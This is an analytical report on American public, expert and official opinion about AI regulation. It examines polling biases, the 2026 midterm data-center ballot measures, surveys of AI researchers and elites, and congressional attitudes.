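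Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, distorts the results more because it puts everyone without an opinion on the same side. Suppose that 30 of every 100 voters agreed with the off switch only out of habit. Without them, 56 would agree and 6 would disagree. Most people would still want an off switch, but the 86% figure would greatly overstate support.

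Pollsters can avoid this bias by making people choose between two policies, and they can test how firmly people hold a view by stating its downside. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes an April survey in which most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. When Napolitan News Service asked about the same trade-off but let people say they were not sure, only 43% favored regulation. A forced choice can turn a plurality into a majority because undecided people have to pick a side.

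The Program for Public Consultation (2024), at the University of Maryland, has respondents read a briefing and judge strong arguments for and against each proposal before making a recommendation. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass tests before release. Very large majorities found the arguments for it convincing, but smaller majorities also found four of the five arguments against it convincing. Quite a few people must have been persuaded by both sides, and their answers in an ordinary poll could easily depend on which side they had heard from more recently.

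Support can nevertheless remain high after a policy briefing. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The Program reports that overall support had slipped from 81% in 2024 to 74% in 2025. Its questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives a response rate of 7.9%, and people willing to work through the briefing may have firmer opinions than those who are not.

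Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment that avoids agreement bias because it gave people no statement to agree with. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which one the person preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. They varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. Choosing safety sometimes meant accepting a feature the person disliked.

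People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points. This gap understates the preference if the features of the two proposals were drawn independently, as is usual in such experiments. Half the pairs would then have offered no choice between safety and innovation, and people would have picked safety about 62% of the time in the other half. The gap between government and company authority was only about a quarter as large.

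A 62% preference is much weaker than the 78% to 8% result in the AI Policy Institute's headline question, but both of Lundgren and Tallberg's options would have regulated AI. On average, people rated even the less popular features above the middle of the scale. Those who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, which would not happen if most answers were random. The main limitation is that the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not the testing of advanced models.

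Real opinions can still be easy to change. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation. The majority in favor of regulation might therefore not survive a long advertising campaign against it.

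Converse's test is how many people give the same answer when researchers interview them again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center re-interviewed 93% of its first sample in 2026, and the share who thought the government had done too little barely changed. But a steady share doesn't show how many individuals gave the same answer twice. If everyone had answered at random with a 68% chance of choosing "too little", the share would have stayed near 68% while about 44% of people switched between that answer and another.

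### Rating every issue or naming one

Polls of voters in the November 2026 midterms seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% a major factor. But Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, as saying AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

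Both results can be right, because NBC asked voters to rate each issue separately and Cygnal apparently asked them to pick one. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption crucial or major, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave one of the top two ratings to nearly four of the five issues. When people can name only one issue, the shares add up to 100%, and AI's share includes only those who choose it over every other issue.

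Suppose 23 of 100 voters call AI crucial, and nearly all of those 23 also call the cost of living or corruption crucial. A pollster then asks all 100 which single issue mattered most. Of the 23, only one names AI, and the other 22 name prices, corruption or something else. AI's share falls from 23% on the first question to 1% on the second, although no voter has changed their mind.

Other polls that asked respondents to name a single issue had results similar to Cygnal's. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% named AI and data centers as the most important issue. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling company TrueDot, 3% named data centers, according to Lundry.

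Rating questions also make it easy for respondents to exaggerate. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". With the other half, it first asked whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably have welcomed a low number, but because the split was random, the 24-point difference must come almost entirely from the wording.

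A legislator wants to know how many people would vote differently because of what she does about AI, which issue rankings don't measure. A voter who ranks AI third might decide on it if she finds two candidates equally good on prices, while one who ranks it first might never vote for the other party anyway. Mills reports that Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies, but people can want a crackdown without choosing their representative on that basis.

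### Regulation without much fear of extinction

People can support AI regulation without fearing an AI catastrophe, though campaigners sometimes treat such support as a sign of that fear. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults through an online panel and estimated that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, while 21% did not. Yet 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

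Answers about extinction depend heavily on the details of the question. In the same poll, 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When YouGov had earlier asked without a time limit, 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. Belief in extinction had no robust link with support for the federal agency, so many people must have wanted regulation for other reasons.

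Support for regulation also varies between polls. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and estimated 70%. Neither figure should be treated as exact.

AI has become far more prominent since then, but the same combination remains. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

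The magazine adds that 25% thought extinction likely and did not rank AI among those issues. This leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and did rank AI among them. Roughly two thirds of the people who gave AI top priority therefore did not expect it to cause extinction, and were presumably worried about jobs, children or something else. The magazine's "don't care" is too harsh, though, because a voter may expect extinction in the distant future or doubt that any candidate would prevent it.

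### What the data center votes show

On November 3, 2026, many Americans could vote on whether to limit data centers, and with them AI's physical expansion. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 local ballot contests, 40 of which were won by the side that wanted limits. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Lundry, who ran his own tracker, counted 47 measures that day, with the same single exception. However, Ballotpedia, the election encyclopedia that published Bonatesta's count, lists 47 for the whole year, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

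These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because most had real consequences, including lost investment and tax revenue. About 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast favored restrictions.

The Cato Institute objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that the measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. But outside Ohio, the restricting side still won 25 of the 26 measures in Lundry's count, which were spread across nine states.

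A better objection is that the towns voting on these measures were not chosen at random. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then listed for the year came from citizens' petitions. People start petitions where they are already angry, so a landslide in those towns can't show how other towns would vote. National surveys partly address this. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), majorities of voters across the country opposed a data center in their own community, and Lundry puts national opposition at 76% overall and 62% among Republicans.

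Cato is right that the content varied, and support varied with it. According to Lundry, the restricting side averaged 79% in votes on a specific project and 78% on blanket bans, but only 51% on five measures that set general procedures without mentioning data centers. It lost only one vote, on one of those five measures, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

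Most AI safety measures are procedures of this kind. In Verasight's national survey, 89% of adults supported independent review, yet a majority in Harwood voted against a form of it. A small town's vote on industrial buildings is weak evidence about national AI policy, but it suggests that people eager to block something they can picture may be lukewarm about a process for reviewing it.

The measures also dealt mainly with electricity and land use, not with dangerous AI. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many applied only above a certain electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. In August, researchers asked a national sample of 1,000 adults to explain any opposition to data centers in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that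 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs.

Distrust of AI probably plays a larger part than the 13% suggests. CBS News found that people who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centers, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. But voters in these contests were not deciding whether a company should test a model before releasing it.

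### Which findings hold up

The most reliable finding is that more people want binding rules for AI than want no rules or voluntary ones. Universities, news organisations and campaigners have all found this in their polls, and it holds when respondents hear counterarguments or are told the costs. The AI Policy Institute also found it under a new president in January 2025, 17 months before the 2026 poll. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose safety mandates and 7% chose no regulation. Those mandates included approval by a government board, which the 2026 question left out, so the rise to 78% may not reflect a change in opinion.

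Testing or independent review before release has the strongest support of any specific measure. Its lowest figure, 59%, comes from a question that named a drawback and put government experts in charge. Support for a ban on more powerful AI is far less reliable. In the June survey, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was guardrails. The 63% therefore mostly reflects opposition to having no rules.

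| Subject | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or review before release | 59%, AI Policy Institute | 89%, Verasight |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 21%, against guardrails, AI Policy Institute | 63%, against no regulation, AI Policy Institute |
| AI's influence on votes in the midterms | 1% name it, Mills | 56% call it crucial or major, Lundry |

American support for international rules also depends on who asks and how. When the AI Policy Institute described shared standards as a way of working with allies, 55% were in favour and 26% against. But voters split almost evenly when Fox News offered acting independently as the alternative. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, although they clearly preferred safety to innovation.

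## Do AI researchers and other highly educated people differ from the public?

AI researchers expect far more good from AI than the public does, but they are almost as likely to worry that the government will regulate it too little. People with high education, high incomes and professional jobs also want AI regulated, though they seem to give safety less weight than the public does when it competes with innovation. The main studies used the same questions for each group they compared. None included questions about the AI safety movement itself, so they can show only whether researchers and graduates see different risks or want different rules from the public.

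### Optimism and regulation

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of two groups that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2024: 5,410 American adults from its probability panel and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

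| Answer | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
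| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

Experts and the public are 39 points apart on whether AI will be good for the country, but only about four points apart on whether regulation will fall short. An expert can be optimistic about AI and still worry about weak rules. For example, an expert who expects hospitals to rely on AI has a strong reason to want it tested first.

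But this question, like most poll questions about regulation, doesn't measure how strict people want the rules to be, so similar percentages could hide disagreement about what a law should contain.

Experts share some of the public's concerns about AI. In the same surveys, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. The public worried much more about job losses (56% against 25% of experts) and about people losing touch with one another (57% against 37%). But experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%).

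Experts also disagree among themselves about the companies. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. People inside companies may know more about the precautions their employers take, or they may be reluctant to think badly of them. Researchers who distrust the companies may also avoid working there. Most of the academics in this survey shared one of the AI safety movement's main complaints, that companies can't be left to police themselves.

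Pew did not weight the experts' answers, because nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. The percentages therefore describe only the people who replied. They are also two years old, and the experts' level of concern may have changed since then, though the public's has barely changed.

Insiders can misjudge the public badly. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought Americans interacted with AI almost constantly or several times a day, while 27% of American adults said they did. Part of the difference may be that people use AI without noticing. In the same interview, Wiblin said that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are insiders who are out of touch with how the public feels. Jack Clark, by contrast, was right that the public was more cautious than the people around him.

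### Machine-learning authors and voters in 2023

A survey conducted before Pew's found a similar gap in how people rate particular dangers. In October 2023, for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 118 people who had published machine-learning papers and 396 registered American voters about 18 harms that advanced AI might cause within a decade or two. The harms included loss of privacy, a financial meltdown, terrorist attacks and human extinction. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each harm was and how much damage it would do.

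Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging than the authors did, and the difference was larger for damage. But the two groups ranked the harms similarly. Both thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do more damage if they happened. They disagreed most clearly about existential risks, which voters thought were more likely, and about misuse by people such as terrorists, which voters thought was more likely and more damaging.

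Voters also wanted slower progress than the authors did. When asked whether to speed AI up, keep the current pace, slow it down or pause indefinitely, the authors were more likely than voters to choose one of the first two options, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. But this question came after the list of 18 disasters. The gap may be wider than it would otherwise have been, because the list may have affected people who had never thought about AI risk more than people who work on AI every day.

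Although the researchers preferred faster progress, they were less willing than voters to let industry manage the risks. Only about 15% of them would leave most of the job to the companies, compared with about 26% of voters. More than half of each group preferred international treaties and organisations, and the researchers were also more willing than voters to rely on national governments.

The study's greatest weakness is its sample. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed about 8,000 authors and offered each a $50 gift card for a ten-minute survey, but only 1.5% completed it. At that rate, a modest difference in willingness to answer can distort the result. If 30% of those emailed wanted to slow AI down and were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 46% of the replies.

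Nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less likely to answer a survey about risk. If they were more likely, the true gap with voters is larger than the study found, and if they were less likely, it is smaller. The researchers came from around the world and the voters only from the United States, so some of the difference may be national. The voter sample also had a design effect of 2.8, so its 396 voters gave about as much information as a simple random sample of 141, with a margin of error of about eight points.

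The study suggests two possible explanations for the gap. Experts may play down dangers that their own work creates, or voters may exaggerate dangers that are vivid and frightening. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts surveyed far more researchers, also in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports responses from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Around 20,000 researchers were invited, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so about 14% took part.

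That is much better than 1.5%, and Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. A check like this can show whether one country's researchers responded more often than another's. It is much harder to find out whether worried researchers responded more often than unworried ones, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't respond.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part because of them. He told Scientific American that many took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is, but one refusal doesn't show how common this was.

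*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the results of a question that asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Since half gave 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The field is therefore deeply divided, and the median alone does not show the large group whose estimates most people would find alarming.

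The third of Americans who told ABC News that the risk of extinction was high did not give a probability, so comparing their answers with that 5% can't show which group worries more.

Researchers' expectations also change quickly. In the 2023 survey, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers the following year and summed up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in the title of its results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A gap between researchers and voters measured in 2023 may well be larger or smaller now.

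### The same sentence at Harvard

In separate surveys, American voters were more likely than Harvard undergraduates to agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of the 1,001 voters in YouGov's July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute agreed, compared with about 40% of the 273 undergraduates the Harvard Undergraduate Association surveyed in 2024.

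Kestin and Soares report both figures and warn against comparing them directly. The main problem is that the two groups differ in several ways. The students answered a year later, were much younger, and came from a single university. If the students were also less inclined than the average voter to agree with a statement out of habit, the agree-or-disagree format would account for part of the gap. Sampling error is a smaller problem, because the gap is 30 points, and with random samples of these sizes, one of more than about seven points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

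A third group at Harvard attended a public talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both of the event's surveys agreed with the same statement. People who go to hear that book discussed are not typical, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Agreement was 40% in one Harvard group and 93% in another, so neither number is a good guide to what people at elite universities think.

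Within the audience, the 25 people who belonged to a university did not differ significantly from the other 64 on any question, but with groups that small, only a very large difference would have been detectable. The undergraduate survey suggests that students at a famous university may be more sceptical of extinction risk than voters. It is worth repeating with a random sample of students and a national poll in the same month.

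### Safety, innovation and who makes the rules

The largest comparison covers graduates and professionals in general. It comes from the seven-country conjoint experiment in which Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, then used those choices to infer what people value.

Each person made nine choices. A computer randomly combined each proposal's aim, rule-maker and national or international reach, so safety and innovation proposals were equally likely to have any given rule-maker or reach. The 12-point preference for safety can therefore be attributed to the safety aim itself.

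Both proposals had the same aim in 43% of pairs. People therefore picked safety about 60.5% of the time when the aims differed, slightly less than the 62% implied by fully independent draws.

The supplement to Lundgren and Tallberg's study compares 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 respondents who met none of these criteria. It leaves out respondents who met only one or two.

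The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among elite respondents, and the preference for government over company authority was 8.6 points larger. If the people in between have intermediate views, the overall results imply that the safety preference was roughly 4 to 8 points among elite respondents and 13 to 17 points among the others. They also imply that elite respondents preferred rules written by governments to rules written by companies by about 7 to 11 points, while the others had almost no preference.

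Well-placed people still leaned towards safety and were more willing than other people to put the state in charge, which doesn't fit the idea that they want AI left alone. In another part of the study, which used a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, people with high education scored about 0.7 points higher than people with low education, other things being equal, and people with high incomes scored about 0.6 points higher than those with low incomes. Occupation made no significant difference.

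These respondents did not need any influence over policy to count as elite. The definition would include a well-paid dentist but exclude a poorly paid adviser to a senator. The result describes well-off professionals in seven countries, and Lundgren and Tallberg label the comparison exploratory because they did not plan it in advance.

The comparison is also weak evidence about Americans. Only 13% of the American respondents, about 268 people, had high incomes, so Americans can make up at most a sixth of the elite group. China and India supplied 29% of the whole sample but 48% of its high-income respondents. Respondents in those two countries had the weakest preference for safety, and Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government authority. Some of the difference between elites and others may therefore be a difference between those two countries and the rest. The supplement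 mentions no adjustment for country in this comparison.

### Position or background

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued more generally, in a 2022 paper that Lundgren and Tallberg cite, that many gaps between elites and the public come from the demographic makeup of elites rather than from their positions or the expertise those positions give them. Elites are more likely to be men and to have degrees, for example. If men and graduates in general hold different views from other people, elites' average views will differ from the public's even if power and inside knowledge don't affect anyone's opinion.

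To take an invented example, suppose that 90 of 100 officials have a degree, compared with 40 of 100 citizens, and that in both groups 50% of graduates and 70% of non-graduates support a strict rule on AI. Support is then 52% among officials and 62% among citizens. Weighting the officials so that graduates make up 40% of them, as they do among citizens, raises their support to 62% and closes the gap, because officials and citizens with the same education support the rule at the same rate.

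If the weighted figure had been 57%, background would have explained half of the gap, and something else, perhaps the job, would have explained the rest.

Pew's surveys can be used to estimate how much of the gap in optimism between AI experts and the public reflects the experts being mostly men. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, about 50% of the experts would have been optimistic, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39.

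So most of the experts' optimism has some other source. Even the women among them were more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect. Education, age and income might account for more of the gap, since AI Impacts noted in 2023 that college-educated Americans were more optimistic about AI. But people who believe in a technology are also more likely to work on it, and weighting by background can't correct for that.

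Even if the gap between officials and the public comes from differences in background, it still matters in politics, because the people who pass laws have those backgrounds. But if officials think as other graduates do, tens of millions of Americans share their view, and calling it the opinion of a small circle of insiders would be misleading.

### Does knowledge explain the gap?

Researchers' much greater knowledge of AI may not fully explain why they worry less than voters do. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the respondents held both opinions.

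The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Field asked how well people knew several of its ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as protecting themselves from being switched off. A third said the same of the alignment problem, the question of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

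Field concludes that advocates should explain their concepts better. This assumes that learning about the ideas makes people worry, but the influence could easily run the other way, since someone who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched has little reason to read about it. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship to which Field belonged, who naturally knew the literature and took the risks seriously. Among 111 respondents, a group like that can create much of a correlation between familiarity and concern.

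The test of knowledge was also narrow. One of the four safety concepts was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. A researcher could build excellent AI systems without hearing of it. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning, but this is equally weak evidence that ignorance causes worry.

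Among the general public, knowing more about AI does not seem to weaken support for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 respondents three factual questions, including which of several companies was an AI company. The roughly 23% who answered all three correctly were somewhat more supportive of regulation than the rest and preferred safety to innovation about as strongly. Answering these questions takes much less knowledge than a researcher has, but if basic knowledge of AI made people less cautious, some sign of it should have appeared in a sample this large.

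Kestin and Soares measured how people's views changed when they heard the arguments at a talk. Beforehand, attendees' estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment did not differ significantly by how much they knew about the subject. The average estimate then rose by 12 points among those who had known a little, 10 among those with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had known a great deal. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

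That last result conflicts with Field's, although the audience had chosen to come and probably included few confirmed sceptics. The rise among newcomers shows that hearing the case can make people more worried, at least in the short term. However, there was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and some people may have given higher numbers because they felt the speaker expected them to.

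### Optimism and trust in the movement

Field's survey is the only one of these that comes close to measuring attitudes to people who work on AI safety. In it, 17% of respondents agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time", and 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. So at least 26% of respondents, more than half of those who thought the risks were overstated, did not agree with this criticism of safety work.

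The respondents from industry disagreed with the statement more strongly than the academics did, and slightly more strongly than the safety researchers. Only about 18 respondents came from industry, so this ordering may be chance. A researcher might also welcome safety work in a laboratory but resent a campaign for a law. Some academics do distrust the campaigners, but more because of the movement's priorities and connections than because of how much good they expect from AI.

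Optimism about AI is poor evidence of distrust in the AI safety movement. The company heads who signed the extinction statement have built their businesses on AI. Among Pew's experts, 56% expected AI to benefit the country and 56% agreed with the movement that the government is likely to regulate it too little, so at least 12% must have held both views.

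## Do legislators and officials want less regulation than voters do?

On the whole, American officials don't seem to want less AI regulation than voters do. Most of the local officials and congressional aides surveyed favour government rules. The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress most clearly resist regulation, even though most Republican voters want strict rules. But no one has surveyed officials and voters with the same question at the same time, so a moderate gap could have gone unnoticed.

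### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

The most careful survey is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). It covered 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT's release, and another 504 in spring 2023. Each round used the same questions and a new random sample drawn by CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys state and local officials.

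| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points overall, while chance could explain a change of about six points with samples of this size. Most of the rise came from Republicans, who went from minority to majority support in a year. The nine-point rise among Democrats is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

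Public opinion moved in the same direction at about the same time, according to Pew's figures on concern and excitement. Support was also at a similar level. In early 2023, 55% of respondents in a Monmouth poll and 70% in a Rethink Priorities poll supported a federal AI agency, compared with the 74% of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI. This comparison may slightly overstate officials' relative support, because agreeing to regulation in general is easier than supporting a new agency. Still, officials were clearly not much less supportive of regulation than voters were.

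The officials also supported some specific rules. Across the two years, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules, 72% favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 52% favoured checking hiring systems for bias. More officials opposed a ban on police use of facial recognition than supported one. Each official saw only five of the 15 policies, chosen at random, so each figure is based on about 330 answers.

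More than half of the officials said they would not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 30% said they would. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. By November 2026, dozens of communities were voting on data centers.

Hatz and colleagues' survey predates most of the current debate. Its questions didn't cover licences for AI developers, a pause in AI development, or testing advanced models before release, and a county commissioner has little say over any of these.

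Federal legislators may also be poorly informed. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues that Congress needs its own independent experts so that it relies less on industry briefings and on fellows, who are outside specialists on temporary placements. Legislators who can't judge a technical claim have to decide whom to believe, so their trust in the AI safety movement matters more than it would on a familiar subject.

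### Congressional aides

Congressional aides do much of the work of drafting federal laws. In a CNCT Capitol Pulse poll of congressional staff, 57% wanted both federal and state rules on AI, 37% wanted only federal rules, 3% wanted only state rules, and 3% preferred presidential executive orders. These figures come from *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, an article on HillFaith, a website for congressional staff. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers, so most of the Republicans disagreed with Trump, who wanted to keep the states out.

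HillFaith gives no sample size, interview dates or question wording. The poll was conducted by February 3, 2026, when the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported it and put the total number of aides at 12,000. Surveys of aides are often very small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) had 85 respondents, which would mean a margin of error of about 11 points even for a simple random sample. HillFaith's figure of 77% support for the mix among Republican women could therefore come from very few people. The mixed option was also described as "reasonable", and if aides saw that word in the question, it probably led some of them to choose that option.

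The poll also can't show how strict aides want the rules to be. An aide who wants a weak federal law to replace California's strict one would choose "federal only", and so would an aide who wants to license every advanced model nationwide.

Voters and aides seem to hold similar views on the states' role. In a poll of 1,022 voters for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (*New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*), 70% said that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI. Among the aides, 60% wanted to keep a role for the states. The poll's question mentioned protecting children and teenagers online, which could easily account for the ten-point difference.

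Capitol Pulse also asked aides whether the government or private industry should regulate AI. HillFaith's undated *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 96% of Democratic aides and 77% of Republican aides chose the government. Its overall figure of 86% is an average of the two parties, not the share of all respondents. That would explain how the figures for aides over 30 (88%) and younger aides (94%) could both be higher than 86%.

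Aides who want Congress to regulate AI may still doubt that it will. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April 2026, only 11% of senior aides thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the end of that Congress. Nearly four times as many thought online protections for children were likely to pass.

### What members of Congress say in public

Members of Congress seldom answer surveys, but the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) surveyed its own members. A large majority voted to oppose a Republican plan to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws. The caucus represents the left wing of the Democratic Party, so the vote is weak evidence of views in Congress as a whole.

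For most other members, researchers have to rely on public statements. Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, collected statements and bills in mid-2026 and sorted about 255 members into three groups: generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. A member who sponsored a bill for more safeguards would probably count as critical, and one who argued for deregulation as positive. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and she changed some labels in response.

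Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive towards AI and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. The parties in Congress seem much further apart than their voters, who differed by only five points when Rutgers University asked about strict regulation.

The comparison with voters is rough, because Mathur's labels combine attitudes to AI with attitudes to regulating it. A Republican who wants faster permits for data centers and mandatory tests for advanced models could fall into either group. Every Republican Mathur spoke to agreed that there should be some regulation. More than half of Congress is also missing from the database or too hard to classify, and members who have said nothing about AI may be less divided than those who have.

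Mathur's correspondence with members' offices shows why public statements are a poor guide to private beliefs. Her first version labelled a dozen more Democrats as critical, and their staff objected that the word was too simple. Representative Dave Min had warned that AI could lead to "a revolution on our hands", but when Mathur contacted him, he sent a statement that also praised AI's innovations, and she moved him to the mixed group. Without such changes, nearly 70% of the Democrats would have been labelled critical, making them look as one-sided as the Republicans.

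Min may have believed both statements. But members have reasons to choose their words carefully, because technology companies donate to campaigns and Republicans risk a quarrel with Trump if they sound too critical. A legislator might be more worried about AI than she admits, or might exaggerate her worry because voters share it.

An independent analyst studied a narrower question, how seriously members of Congress take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One language model searched for every member's public statements on AI, and a second scored each member on how seriously they took AGI and how concerned they were about existential risk and competition with China. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members. Only about 20 members clearly took AGI seriously, and they came from both parties, although those most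 concerned about existential risk were mostly Democrats. The analyst acknowledged that the scores are noisy, and a member who never mentions AGI in public may still think about it.

These results are compatible with Mathur's. One legislator who expects very powerful AI may conclude that the government should restrain it, while another may conclude that the United States must build it before China does. Several of the Republicans who took AGI seriously spoke only about the race with China.

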